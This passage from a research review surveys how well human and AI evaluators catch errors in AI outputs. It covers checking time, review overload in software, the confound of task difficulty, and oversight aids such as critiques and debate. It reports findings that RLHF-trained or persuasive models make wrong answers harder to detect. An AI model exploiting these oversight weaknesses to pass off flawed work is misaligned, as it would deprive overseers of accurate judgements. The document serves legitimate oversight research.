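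They object to automated proof on three grounds: specification, regress and utility. The 38 theorems whose code didn't state the main result are an example of a specification problem. Regress is the old worry about who checks the checker, and Lean's soundness bug shows that this can be a problem in practice. On utility, they argue that "solving" a problem adds little to mathematics if no one understands the solution.

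In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman (2026) partly agrees. He believes results that Lean has checked, but regards believing them as trusting an authority. He would not say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Castillo-Ramirez's experience suggests that AI systems could ease the shortage of attention by directing referees to passages with possible errors. He can confirm a specific counterexample in a few minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. Zeilberger likewise expects careful, Lean-based reports to help authors, although he has reservations about the quality of DeepMind's code. But both examples are about finding errors, and when a search finds none, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the proof.

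Lean helps more with that decision because it reduces how much people must read. If each of the 290 theorems with code needed as much checking as the one on Brownian motion, mathematicians would have to read about 4,000 of some 66,000 definitions and statements, a large job but manageable for a whole profession. Reading them would establish which theorems are true, but DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about understanding would remain. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean code, so mathematicians must still read those proofs or have someone formalise them.

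## How much time and effort checking takes

People judge outputs more accurately when they have enough time to check them. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know how much time and effort the evaluators spent.

### The same questions with and without a time limit

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people from the same pool of 45 answer reading questions with and without a time limit. With the limit, they read a question and its four possible answers, then had 45 seconds to search a long passage. They got 48.2% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Without the limit, they read the whole passage, answered 20 questions about it, and got 91.2% right.

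The design widened this gap because question writers earned a bonus for clear questions that most timed readers got wrong, and Pang and colleagues dropped questions on which untimed readers did not agree. Timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search.

The untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each passage and its 20 questions, or less than three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had three minutes per question, which was too short to read the passage. Bowman and colleagues estimate that reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes. The untimed readers did much better with a similar average time per question because they could read the passage once and then answer all the questions about it.

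A little extra time may not improve accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question. Some saw excerpts from the passage and an argument for each answer. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In the main experiment, most people answered before their time ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Even two minutes is far too short to read the passage, so the extra time only allowed more searching.

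A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges five minutes and used the 16 best from a pilot group of 32. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them.

### A speed and accuracy curve for AI images

Few experiments have varied how long people can look at AI output. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes one in which more than 50,000 visitors to a public website judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly allowed 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each image, or unlimited time.

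Visitors were right 77% of the time with 5 seconds, 80% with 10 and 82% with 20, so the benefit of extra time shrank quickly. People did worse than chance on 43% of images with one second, and on 17% with either 20 seconds or unlimited time.

The random time limits matter because people who choose their own pace spend longer on items they find hard. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right in 74.1% of their slower judgements and 67.3% of their faster ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested people on real and synthetic photographs for use as legal evidence, slower judgements were less accurate. Neither result shows how accurate the same people would be if they had more time for the same items.

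### Time allowed in the main studies

In studies of evaluators, checking one item takes anywhere from under a minute to most of a working day. In one of the quickest tasks, from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), members of the public checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The table includes the group that could search the full article.

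| Study and task | Time per item | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, timed reading | 45 seconds | 48% | 25% |
| Irons and colleagues, extracted details | 46 seconds on average, no limit | 86% | 50% |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round of arguments | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 50% |
| Pang and colleagues, untimed reading | Just under 3 minutes on average | 91% | 25% |
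| Wen and colleagues, reading | 3 minutes | 57–59% before RLHF, 42–52% after | 50% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-round study, first judgement | 5 minutes | 73% | 50% |
| Bowman and colleagues, reading without AI help | 5 minutes | 49% | 25% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 minutes | 69% before RLHF, 54% after | 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, specialist questions | About 20 minutes | 74% | 50% |
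| GPQA, non-specialists | More than 30 minutes | 34% | 25% |
| First Proof, June referees | Two days for about three proofs | Unknown | – |

Accuracy figures in this table are not comparable across studies. GPQA's non-specialists did far worse in half an hour than Irons and colleagues' participants did in 46 seconds, but they had to answer graduate-level science questions, while the others looked up facts in a short article. The studies also differ in the score someone would get by guessing or by always trusting the AI. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 70% in Irons and colleagues' study and 75% in Recchia and colleagues'.

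### Why longer outputs are harder to check

Suppose an argument has 40 steps, one of which is flawed, and a careful reader who reaches the flawed step spots the flaw 80% of the time. If the reader has time to check n of the N steps, chosen at random, then

catch rate = 0.8 × n/N.

A reader who checks 10 of the 40 steps catches the flaw 20% of the time, and one who checks all 40 catches it 80% of the time. If the argument has 200 steps, a reader who checks 10 with the same skill and effort catches the flaw only 4% of the time. To get back to 20%, the reader would have to check 50 steps.

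The result depends on the longer argument still having only one flaw. If it had five, one for every 40 steps, a reader who checked 10 steps at random would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one. Checking a fixed number of steps therefore becomes less effective when outputs grow longer without containing more mistakes, as may happen when models become more reliable. A reader who can guess which steps are most likely to contain a flaw will do better than one who picks at random.

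Length is only a rough guide to how much work checking takes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, points out that checking time also depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the researcher knows and what is at stake.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 24 people judged 15 AI explanations of 42 to 150 words. They caught an estimated 25% of the wrong explanations when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Only seven explanations were wrong, so the differences may reflect those particular questions. The researchers also put every error in the conclusion, where readers would see it however long the explanation was.

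### Errors that more time does not reveal

The reader in the example might catch only 80% of flaws for either of two reasons. The reader's attention may lapse at random, in which case a second reading would catch 80% of the missed flaws and raise the catch rate to 96%. Or 20% of flaws may be of a kind that the reader cannot recognise, in which case the catch rate would still be 80% after ten readings.

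More time seems to correct some errors but not others. With 20 seconds instead of one, people could judge many of the AI images they had got wrong, but even unlimited time did not help with about one image in six. Doing research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged programs less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF, even though they spent slightly longer on each program.

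People can also take more time and still be less accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but were less accurate than people under less pressure. Time pressure also slightly lowered accuracy and made people rely more on the AI. Reliance rose in a pathology study too, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the AI.

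### Review time as AI produces more

The best data on checking at work come from programming, because software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

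The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. Human review became rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
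| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found that the problem was the total amount of code, not a sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, although that measure misses unnoticed faults. Reviewers also did not treat AI-written changes more casually than others. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same author in the same month.

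*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public projects for AI research and development. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while the rate of human comments fell to 36% of its starting level on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the others. Because comments became rarer on both, the decline is more likely due to overloaded reviewers than to special trust in AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) also reports that code changes became larger and more numerous, and that the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

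Some evidence points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. That figure doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that the size and number of AI-written changes led to shallow or missed reviews, and one said that their colleagues wanted approval rather than a review.

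Reviewers also check AI-written code differently. Rahman and colleagues asked developers to rank eight review activities by the time they took, with 1 taking the most. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes (an average of 4.91) than for human-written ones (5.98). Using an AI reviewer does not always reduce the workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of public projects had more pull requests to deal with after adopting one.

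There is less evidence about text. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that used AI under time pressure. All three reported that they could not absorb its results fast enough. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, the stage where the team could not have recovered from a mistake.

Higher accuracy may not make up for the growth in volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI. If better screening halves its error rate, it will still approve 1.5 times as many harmful applications as before.

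### Effort at constant accuracy

Most studies give evaluators a fixed amount of time and measure their accuracy, but researchers could also measure how much time evaluators need to reach a set accuracy. In the example above, they would report that the longer argument takes five times as much work to check at the same catch rate. Developers could then see how much work it would take to keep checking as reliable as before.

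Evaluators can miss flaws because they lack time or because they lack ability. Suppose the target is to catch 90% of flaws. A reader who misses one flaw in five through random lapses in attention can reach the target in the 40-step argument by checking every step once and 25 of them again. The 200-step argument takes five times as much work. A reader who misses one flaw in five because they cannot recognise it will never reach the target, however often they recheck, so the developer needs a more knowledgeable evaluator.

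*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) argues for reporting response time alongside accuracy. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) divides accuracy by response time, which is a poor way to combine them because it rewards haste. By that measure, Pang and colleagues' timed readers scored about 64 percentage points per minute and the untimed readers about 33, although the timed readers got more than half the questions wrong.

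Overall accuracy is not a safe target either, as Irons and colleagues' study illustrates. Besides the group with the full article, one group saw three relevant passages and another saw an AI's explanation of the answer. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so the catch rates and wrongful rejections below follow from the published accuracy and approval rates:

| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | Right answers wrongly rejected |
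|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People who saw the AI explanation missed more than twice as many errors as those with the full article, even though the explanation seems to save 45% of the time and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was only slightly lower (a d′ of about 1.8 compared with 2.0), so the explanation mainly made them readier to accept answers. A fair comparison of effort must therefore hold constant both the share of errors caught and the share of right answers rejected.

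To measure how much longer evaluators need to check a stronger model's outputs, researchers would have to set the time limits themselves, because factors other than an answer's quality affect how long people spend checking it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing an AI's response, but 55.0 seconds if the AI had first asked them clarifying questions. They spent less time on both right and wrong responses. Researchers could randomly assign time limits for checking outputs from a weaker and a stronger model, plot accuracy against time for each, and compare how long evaluators need to reach the same accuracy. No such experiment on answers, code or proofs appears to exist.

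## Separating hard tasks from sophisticated answers

Evaluators' catch rates can fall from one model to the next even if the newer model's answers are no more convincing. People give stronger models harder tasks, and even on the same tasks, a stronger model usually fails mainly on the hard ones, so a larger share of its errors occurs on tasks that evaluators struggle to judge. Task difficulty is therefore a confound, as is verification effort, which the previous section covers.

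### How the mix of errors changes the catch rate

Suppose evaluators check errors by a weak model and a strong one, on tasks that are either easy or hard for people.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its errors that fall on easy tasks | 80% | 10% |
| Catch rate on easy tasks | 80% | 70% |
| Catch rate on hard tasks | 50% | 40% |
| Overall catch rate | 74% | 43% |

The overall catch rate is a weighted average: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% for the weak model, and 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43% for the strong one. Of this 31-point drop, 10 points are due to sophistication, since the catch rate falls by 10 points on tasks of equal difficulty. The other 21 points come from the change in the mix of tasks. The share of errors on hard tasks rises from 20% to 90%, and catch rates are 30 points lower on those tasks, which lowers the overall rate by 0.7 × 30 = 21 points.

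Giving both models the same tasks does not remove the problem. Suppose each attempts 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The weak model fails on 320 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, and the strong model fails on 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. These failures produce the shares in the table.

The split into 10 and 21 points is clean only because sophistication lowers the catch rate by the same amount on easy and hard tasks. If the strong model's catch rates were 75% and 35%, sophistication would lower the rate by 5 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. The average drop would be 7 points when weighted by the weak model's mix of errors and 14 when weighted by the strong model's. Both averages are valid, so researchers should report the rates for each difficulty separately.

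The confound can also hide a real effect. Suppose the weak model fails on 100 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, while the strong model fails on 100 easy tasks and only 40 hard ones. With the catch rates in the table, the overall rate falls from 66.7% to 61.4%. That 5.3-point drop is about half of the true 10-point effect.

### Thirty-two models and five kinds of task

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the fullest early attempt to take difficulty into account. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who had AI models check one another's solutions.) Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested ten GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with ten LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models, and scored about 4.2 million answers automatically.

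Each kind of task had its own measure of difficulty:

- **Addition:** the number of times a digit has to be carried.
- **Anagrams:** the number of letters.
- **Geography:** how obscure the city in the question is.
- **Science:** human ratings of questions that ranged from basic science to GPQA.
- **Transforming information**, such as rearranging a schedule: the length of the texts and how much has to change.

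In a first study with human participants, the researchers converted these measures to one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail a question. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" about 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto about 92. The participants were mostly non-experts, so some subject areas had few easy questions.

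All the models made more errors on harder tasks, but almost all made some errors on easy ones too. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Researchers therefore can't assume that a stronger model's errors have shifted towards hard tasks. When a model improves mainly on harder tasks, the confound with task difficulty hides an effect of sophistication.

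Early models also often failed by producing something that was not an answer at all, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. This change alone can lower the share of failures that evaluators catch. For example, evaluators who reject every non-answer and half of all wrong answers catch 80% of failures when 60% of the failures are non-answers, and 50% when none are. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues avoided this problem by counting non-answers separately.

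### Whether people noticed the errors

In a second study, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct, which participants typically did with 10% to 40% of wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*.

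The researchers plotted these mistakes against difficulty to look for a safe region, where the model rarely errs and people notice when it does. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. The other three kinds of task had no safe region, even among questions people considered easy.

People also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, although more of the answers were wrong. If they rejected 30% of answers at every difficulty level, for example, they could catch every error where 30% of answers were wrong, but at most a third of the errors where 90% were wrong. The participants could tell which questions were hard and could have chosen "unsure" (AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study), but they still often accepted wrong answers.

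This is good evidence that difficulty affects how well people evaluate answers, but little evidence about sophistication. The paper reports people's mistakes by difficulty and not by model, so it does not show whether GPT-4's errors were harder to notice than GPT-3's on equally difficult questions. "Less reliable" in the title describes the models' answers, not people's judgments of them. If the outputs came from models of different strength, even the relationship between difficulty and people's mistakes is uncertain, because weaker models would have contributed more of the errors on easy questions.

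The models were already old when the study appeared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions, Pablo Haya reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the paper's own examples of GPT-4's failures. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models showed the same weaknesses. Hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. Vendrow and colleagues tested models more systematically and found that, even after they removed faulty questions from their benchmarks of simple tasks, almost every leading model of early 2025 still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

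No published study appears to have repeated the human half of the work with the leading models of 2026.

### Newer models, with AI judges

The nearest substitute, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), uses AI judges. Three small commercial models judged answers from seven other models to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The judges first saw only the question and the answer, and could reason briefly. They then judged the answer together with the answering model's explanation, without extra reasoning.

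This procedure sorts wrong answers by how hard they are to spot without an explanation. On MMLU, the practice-exam questions, the judges' catch rates once they had the explanation were as follows:

| Model | Correct answers | Catch rate on errors missed from the answer alone | Catch rate on errors spotted from the answer alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 48% | 84% | 66% |
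| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 33% | 66% | 49% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 32% | 84% | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 7% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% | 16% |

The last column gives both groups of errors equal weight for every model, so a different mix of the two can't explain the differences between models. The judges still caught a far smaller share of errors from three of the four larger models than from the small ones. The exception is Qwen3, which is about as accurate as Grok-4, so errors do not become harder to spot simply because a model gets more questions right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the judges caught about 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors in both groups, an overall rate at least as high as for the small models.

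The gaps on easier material look even larger but are weaker evidence. Qwen3 got 97.8% of grade-school mathematics questions right, or about four wrong answers per 200 questions. With so few errors, a couple of faulty gold labels could account for much of a low catch rate.

Two limits apply to all these figures. A task is not necessarily hard for people just because an AI judge finds an answer to it hard to assess. The human part of the study, in which 19 students judged answers to 40 mathematics problems, was meant to check that AI judges behave like people, not to compare models. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

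In *Variation in Verification*, described earlier, Zhou and colleagues come closer to a full separation. They found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch, and they also sorted their 4,444 problems into four levels of difficulty, according to how often the models solved them. Catch rates showed no clear trend with difficulty, so for these AI judges, a shift of errors towards harder problems would not have lowered the catch rate much. If the same held in the worked example, nearly the whole gap would be due to sophistication.

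Difficulty still made the AI judges less accurate, because they often got hard problems wrong themselves and then rejected correct solutions. People who can't attempt a hard problem may instead trust the solution, as the participants in the *Nature* study often seem to have done. The catch rate doesn't count correct solutions that were rejected, so on its own it can make difficulty look harmless for AI judges and serious for people.

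### Several models answering the same items

Researchers most often separate task difficulty from answer sophistication by having several models answer the same tasks. This ensures that the stronger model does not receive harder tasks, but it may still make its errors on different tasks than the weaker models do.

Zhu and colleagues also followed single models through training. When Tulu3.1-8B went through direct preference optimisation, the judges' catch rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 72% to 60% for errors they had missed when they saw only the answer. The researchers suggest that this training makes wrong answers look more convincing. But the share of the model's answers that were wrong fell too, from 34% to 18%, so the selection effect described earlier could also explain the lower catch rate.

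### Only the items that every model got wrong

Researchers can remove this difference by keeping only items that all the models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with their two versions of each model. The items are then identical, but they are unusual. They exclude tasks that only the strong model gets wrong, as well as the many that only the weak model gets wrong.

Items that both models get wrong also include a high share of faulty gold labels, since a wrong label marks every model that answers correctly as mistaken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong and both models answer those items correctly. If the models also share 50 real errors, 20 of the 70 items they both appear to get wrong, or 29%, are faulty. Because the same faulty items count against both models, they tend to shrink the difference between them. If evaluators catch 70% of the weak model's real errors and 50% of the strong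 model's, and reject 10% of the mislabelled answers, the measured rates are about 53% and 39%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

Two wrong answers to the same problem can also contain different amounts of error. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024), a study of training data, compared models that reached wrong final answers about equally often and found that some made fewer faulty steps. Its hard problems took about 13 steps to solve. Someone who reads five of 13 steps at random, and recognises any faulty step they read, has a 38% chance of finding an error if one step is faulty and a 98% chance if six are. A stronger model's wrong answer can therefore be harder to catch because more of it is right, even if it is no more persuasive. Changing the model's tone would not remove this effect of sophistication.

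### Planted errors

Researchers can control the errors in AI outputs by planting them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) started with sound AI-written reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures. They left some of it intact and inserted one type of error into the rest. Separately, they varied whether the tone was hedged, neutral or confident. Each of 800 people saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

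| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing a step or premise | 39.4% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% |

A confident tone multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.6, which would lower a 69% catch rate to about 58%. That estimate also covers sound reasoning, so people may have become more reluctant to report errors in general without becoming worse at telling good reasoning from bad. A related experiment, *Human feedback is not gold standard*, varied how assertive and complex AI outputs were and found that assertiveness distorted people's sense of how many factual errors they contained.

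These experiments can show that a particular feature matters, whatever the task. But the researchers, not a model, choose which errors people see. Park and colleagues found that missing steps, the hardest of the three error types to notice, were also the most common in the models' unedited reasoning. People would catch 58% of errors if the three types were equally common, but about 45% if eight in ten errors were missing steps. To predict catch rates for a new model, researchers would need to know its mix of errors, some of which might fit none of the three types.

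### Separate terms for evaluator, item and model

Statistical analysis can separate the causes after the data are in. In a simple version, each evaluator, item and model has its own number:

log-odds of catching an error = a (evaluator's skill) − b (item's difficulty) − c (model's sophistication).

If *c* is larger for the strong model, its errors are harder for the same evaluator to catch than the weak model's errors on the same item.

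The formula can't separate *b* from *c* when only one model gets an item wrong, because a low catch rate on that item could come from a large value of either. If the analysis estimates every *b* freely, only items that at least two models got wrong help to compare the models, so the comparison again depends on the unusual items described above.

Analysts can use the rest of the data by assuming that item difficulties are random draws from one distribution. This usually requires an item's difficulty to be unrelated to which model failed on it, but the confound makes that doubtful. An independent measure of how hard each item is for people would help. The formula also assumes that sophistication has the same effect on easy and hard tasks, so researchers should test a version that lets the effect differ.

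### The experiment that would settle it

A crossed experiment would combine every level of task difficulty with every level of model sophistication. Researchers would first have people attempt the tasks, then classify each task as easy or hard by how many people succeed. They would then have a weak and a strong model answer each task many times, so that they could collect right and wrong outputs from both models at both levels of difficulty.

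They would assign these outputs to evaluators at random, without naming the model, and never show anyone the same task twice. They would also set the time limits at random and recheck the gold labels, including a sample of those that agree with the models. They could then measure how often evaluators caught wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones for each combination. If evaluators were less able to tell the strong model's right answers from its wrong ones at the same difficulty and time limit, sophistication would be a cause. If they did worse only on hard tasks, whichever model had answered, difficulty would explain the decline.

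The hardest part is finding enough of the strong model's errors on easy tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in evaluators' accuracy from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 293 independent verdicts on wrong outputs from each model. A model that fails on 5 of 900 easy tasks would have to produce about 53,000 outputs to yield that many errors, compared with about 820 for the weak model. In mathematics and programming, software can find the errors by checking answers automatically, but few other fields allow this. Errors that rare may also be unusual, for instance because the question is ambiguous, so some selection would remain even among easy tasks.

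One more comparison would show whether sophisticated errors are hard to catch because of how the answers are written or because of the kinds of errors they contain. The strong model could rewrite the weak model's wrong answers without correcting them. If evaluators missed more errors in the rewritten versions than in the originals, the better writing would be making errors harder to catch. If they missed still more of the strong model's own errors on the same tasks, the kind of error would matter too.

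Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with AI judges, using a small model to rewrite answers in three styles. The rewrites changed the judges' performance by between −0.08 and +0.04, with no consistent direction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. Rewriting helped reliably only when it added information, such as the results of fact-checking on factual questions. But a small model is not a very skilled writer, and nobody has run the comparison with a leading model and human evaluators.

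## Whether AI assistance restores accuracy

Another AI can help evaluators look for errors that are hard to catch. It can criticise the output, argue against it, gather evidence about it or judge it in the evaluator's place. This help should also get better as models improve. But the helper can be wrong too, so evaluators benefit only if they can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

### Written critiques

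*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough.

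CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to their limited knowledge of things like particular Python libraries. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

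The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

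These results provide little evidence about the errors that matter most, natural ones that people overlook, because people had made the inserted bugs and a human reviewer had already caught all the natural bugs. A further test came closer to covering such errors by using answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers and a contractor re-examined it with the critique, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Part of this gap arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and there were no gold labels to show whether the lower ratings were right.

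Automated review has since become common in software, including at the company He and colleagues studied, but their study did not measure how many faults these reviews catch.

### Two advisers or one

Researchers usually compare debate, in which two advisers defend opposing answers, with consultancy, in which the evaluator questions only one adviser. In the two best-known experiments with human evaluators, the researchers told the single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time.

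*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used both GPT-4 and people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as advisers. The advisers could read a story from QuALITY, while the evaluators saw only the arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used a similar design with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and 21 evaluators.

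| Study and advisers | Evaluators' accuracy after a debate | Evaluators' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Evaluators who saw only the question and the two answers in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time.

A single adviser can hide evidence that an opponent in a debate could quote. In 52% of the mistakes evaluators made with a single human adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the evaluator failed to get the key passage out of them. Evaluators needed an opponent less when the adviser was GPT-4, because it argued badly for wrong answers. Human advisers defending the wrong answer convinced evaluators 40% of the time, but evaluators were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% when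 it defended the right one.

### More persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were by having one model write several versions of an argument and another pick the most convincing. Accuracy fell as a single adviser became more persuasive, but rose as both debaters did.

A hypothetical example shows why greater persuasiveness could affect accuracy differently with a single adviser than in a debate. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of a single adviser's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If half of the adviser's answers are right, the evaluator's accuracy is 70%. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and these rates rise to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65%. In a debate, greater persuasiveness on both sides partly cancels out, so the effect on accuracy depends on which side gains more. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the side with the right answer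 gained more.

These results on persuasiveness come from AI judges, and the evidence from human judges is weaker. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 78% of the time when GPT-4 debated and 84% when skilled people did. With one adviser instead of a debate, they were right 80% of the time when the adviser was GPT-4 and 74% when it was a skilled person. Either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers added some of the conditions partway through the study.

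Debate may also have done well because the evaluators could not see the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, the judge was usually more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Debate helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, mostly on the questions with a hidden text. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues' evaluators, who could search the story themselves, gained nothing from reading arguments for both answers.

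### When the adviser is usually right

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it would have chosen itself, because ordinary chatbots do not defend a wrong answer in half of all cases. The adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The AI judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

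Adding an opponent made the AI judges reject many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. They were no more accurate overall than with the single adviser, and they were less accurate on the hidden-text questions.

Whether debate works better than a single adviser depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge with a single adviser accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 10% of wrong ones, while a judge in a debate accepts 82% and rejects 45%.

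| How often the model is right | Judge's accuracy with one adviser | Judge's accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 71% |
| 84% | 77% | 76% |
| 95% | 86% | 80% |

With these rates, debate lowers overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 81% of the time. In 2,000 answers from the model that is right 95% of the time, the judge would accept 55 wrong answers after debates, compared with 90 with one adviser, but would reject 342 right answers instead of 190.

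Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges caught fewer wrong answers when the adviser had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. The researchers suspect that an adviser chooses wrong answers mostly on harder questions. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well evaluators would catch the mistakes a model makes in everyday use.

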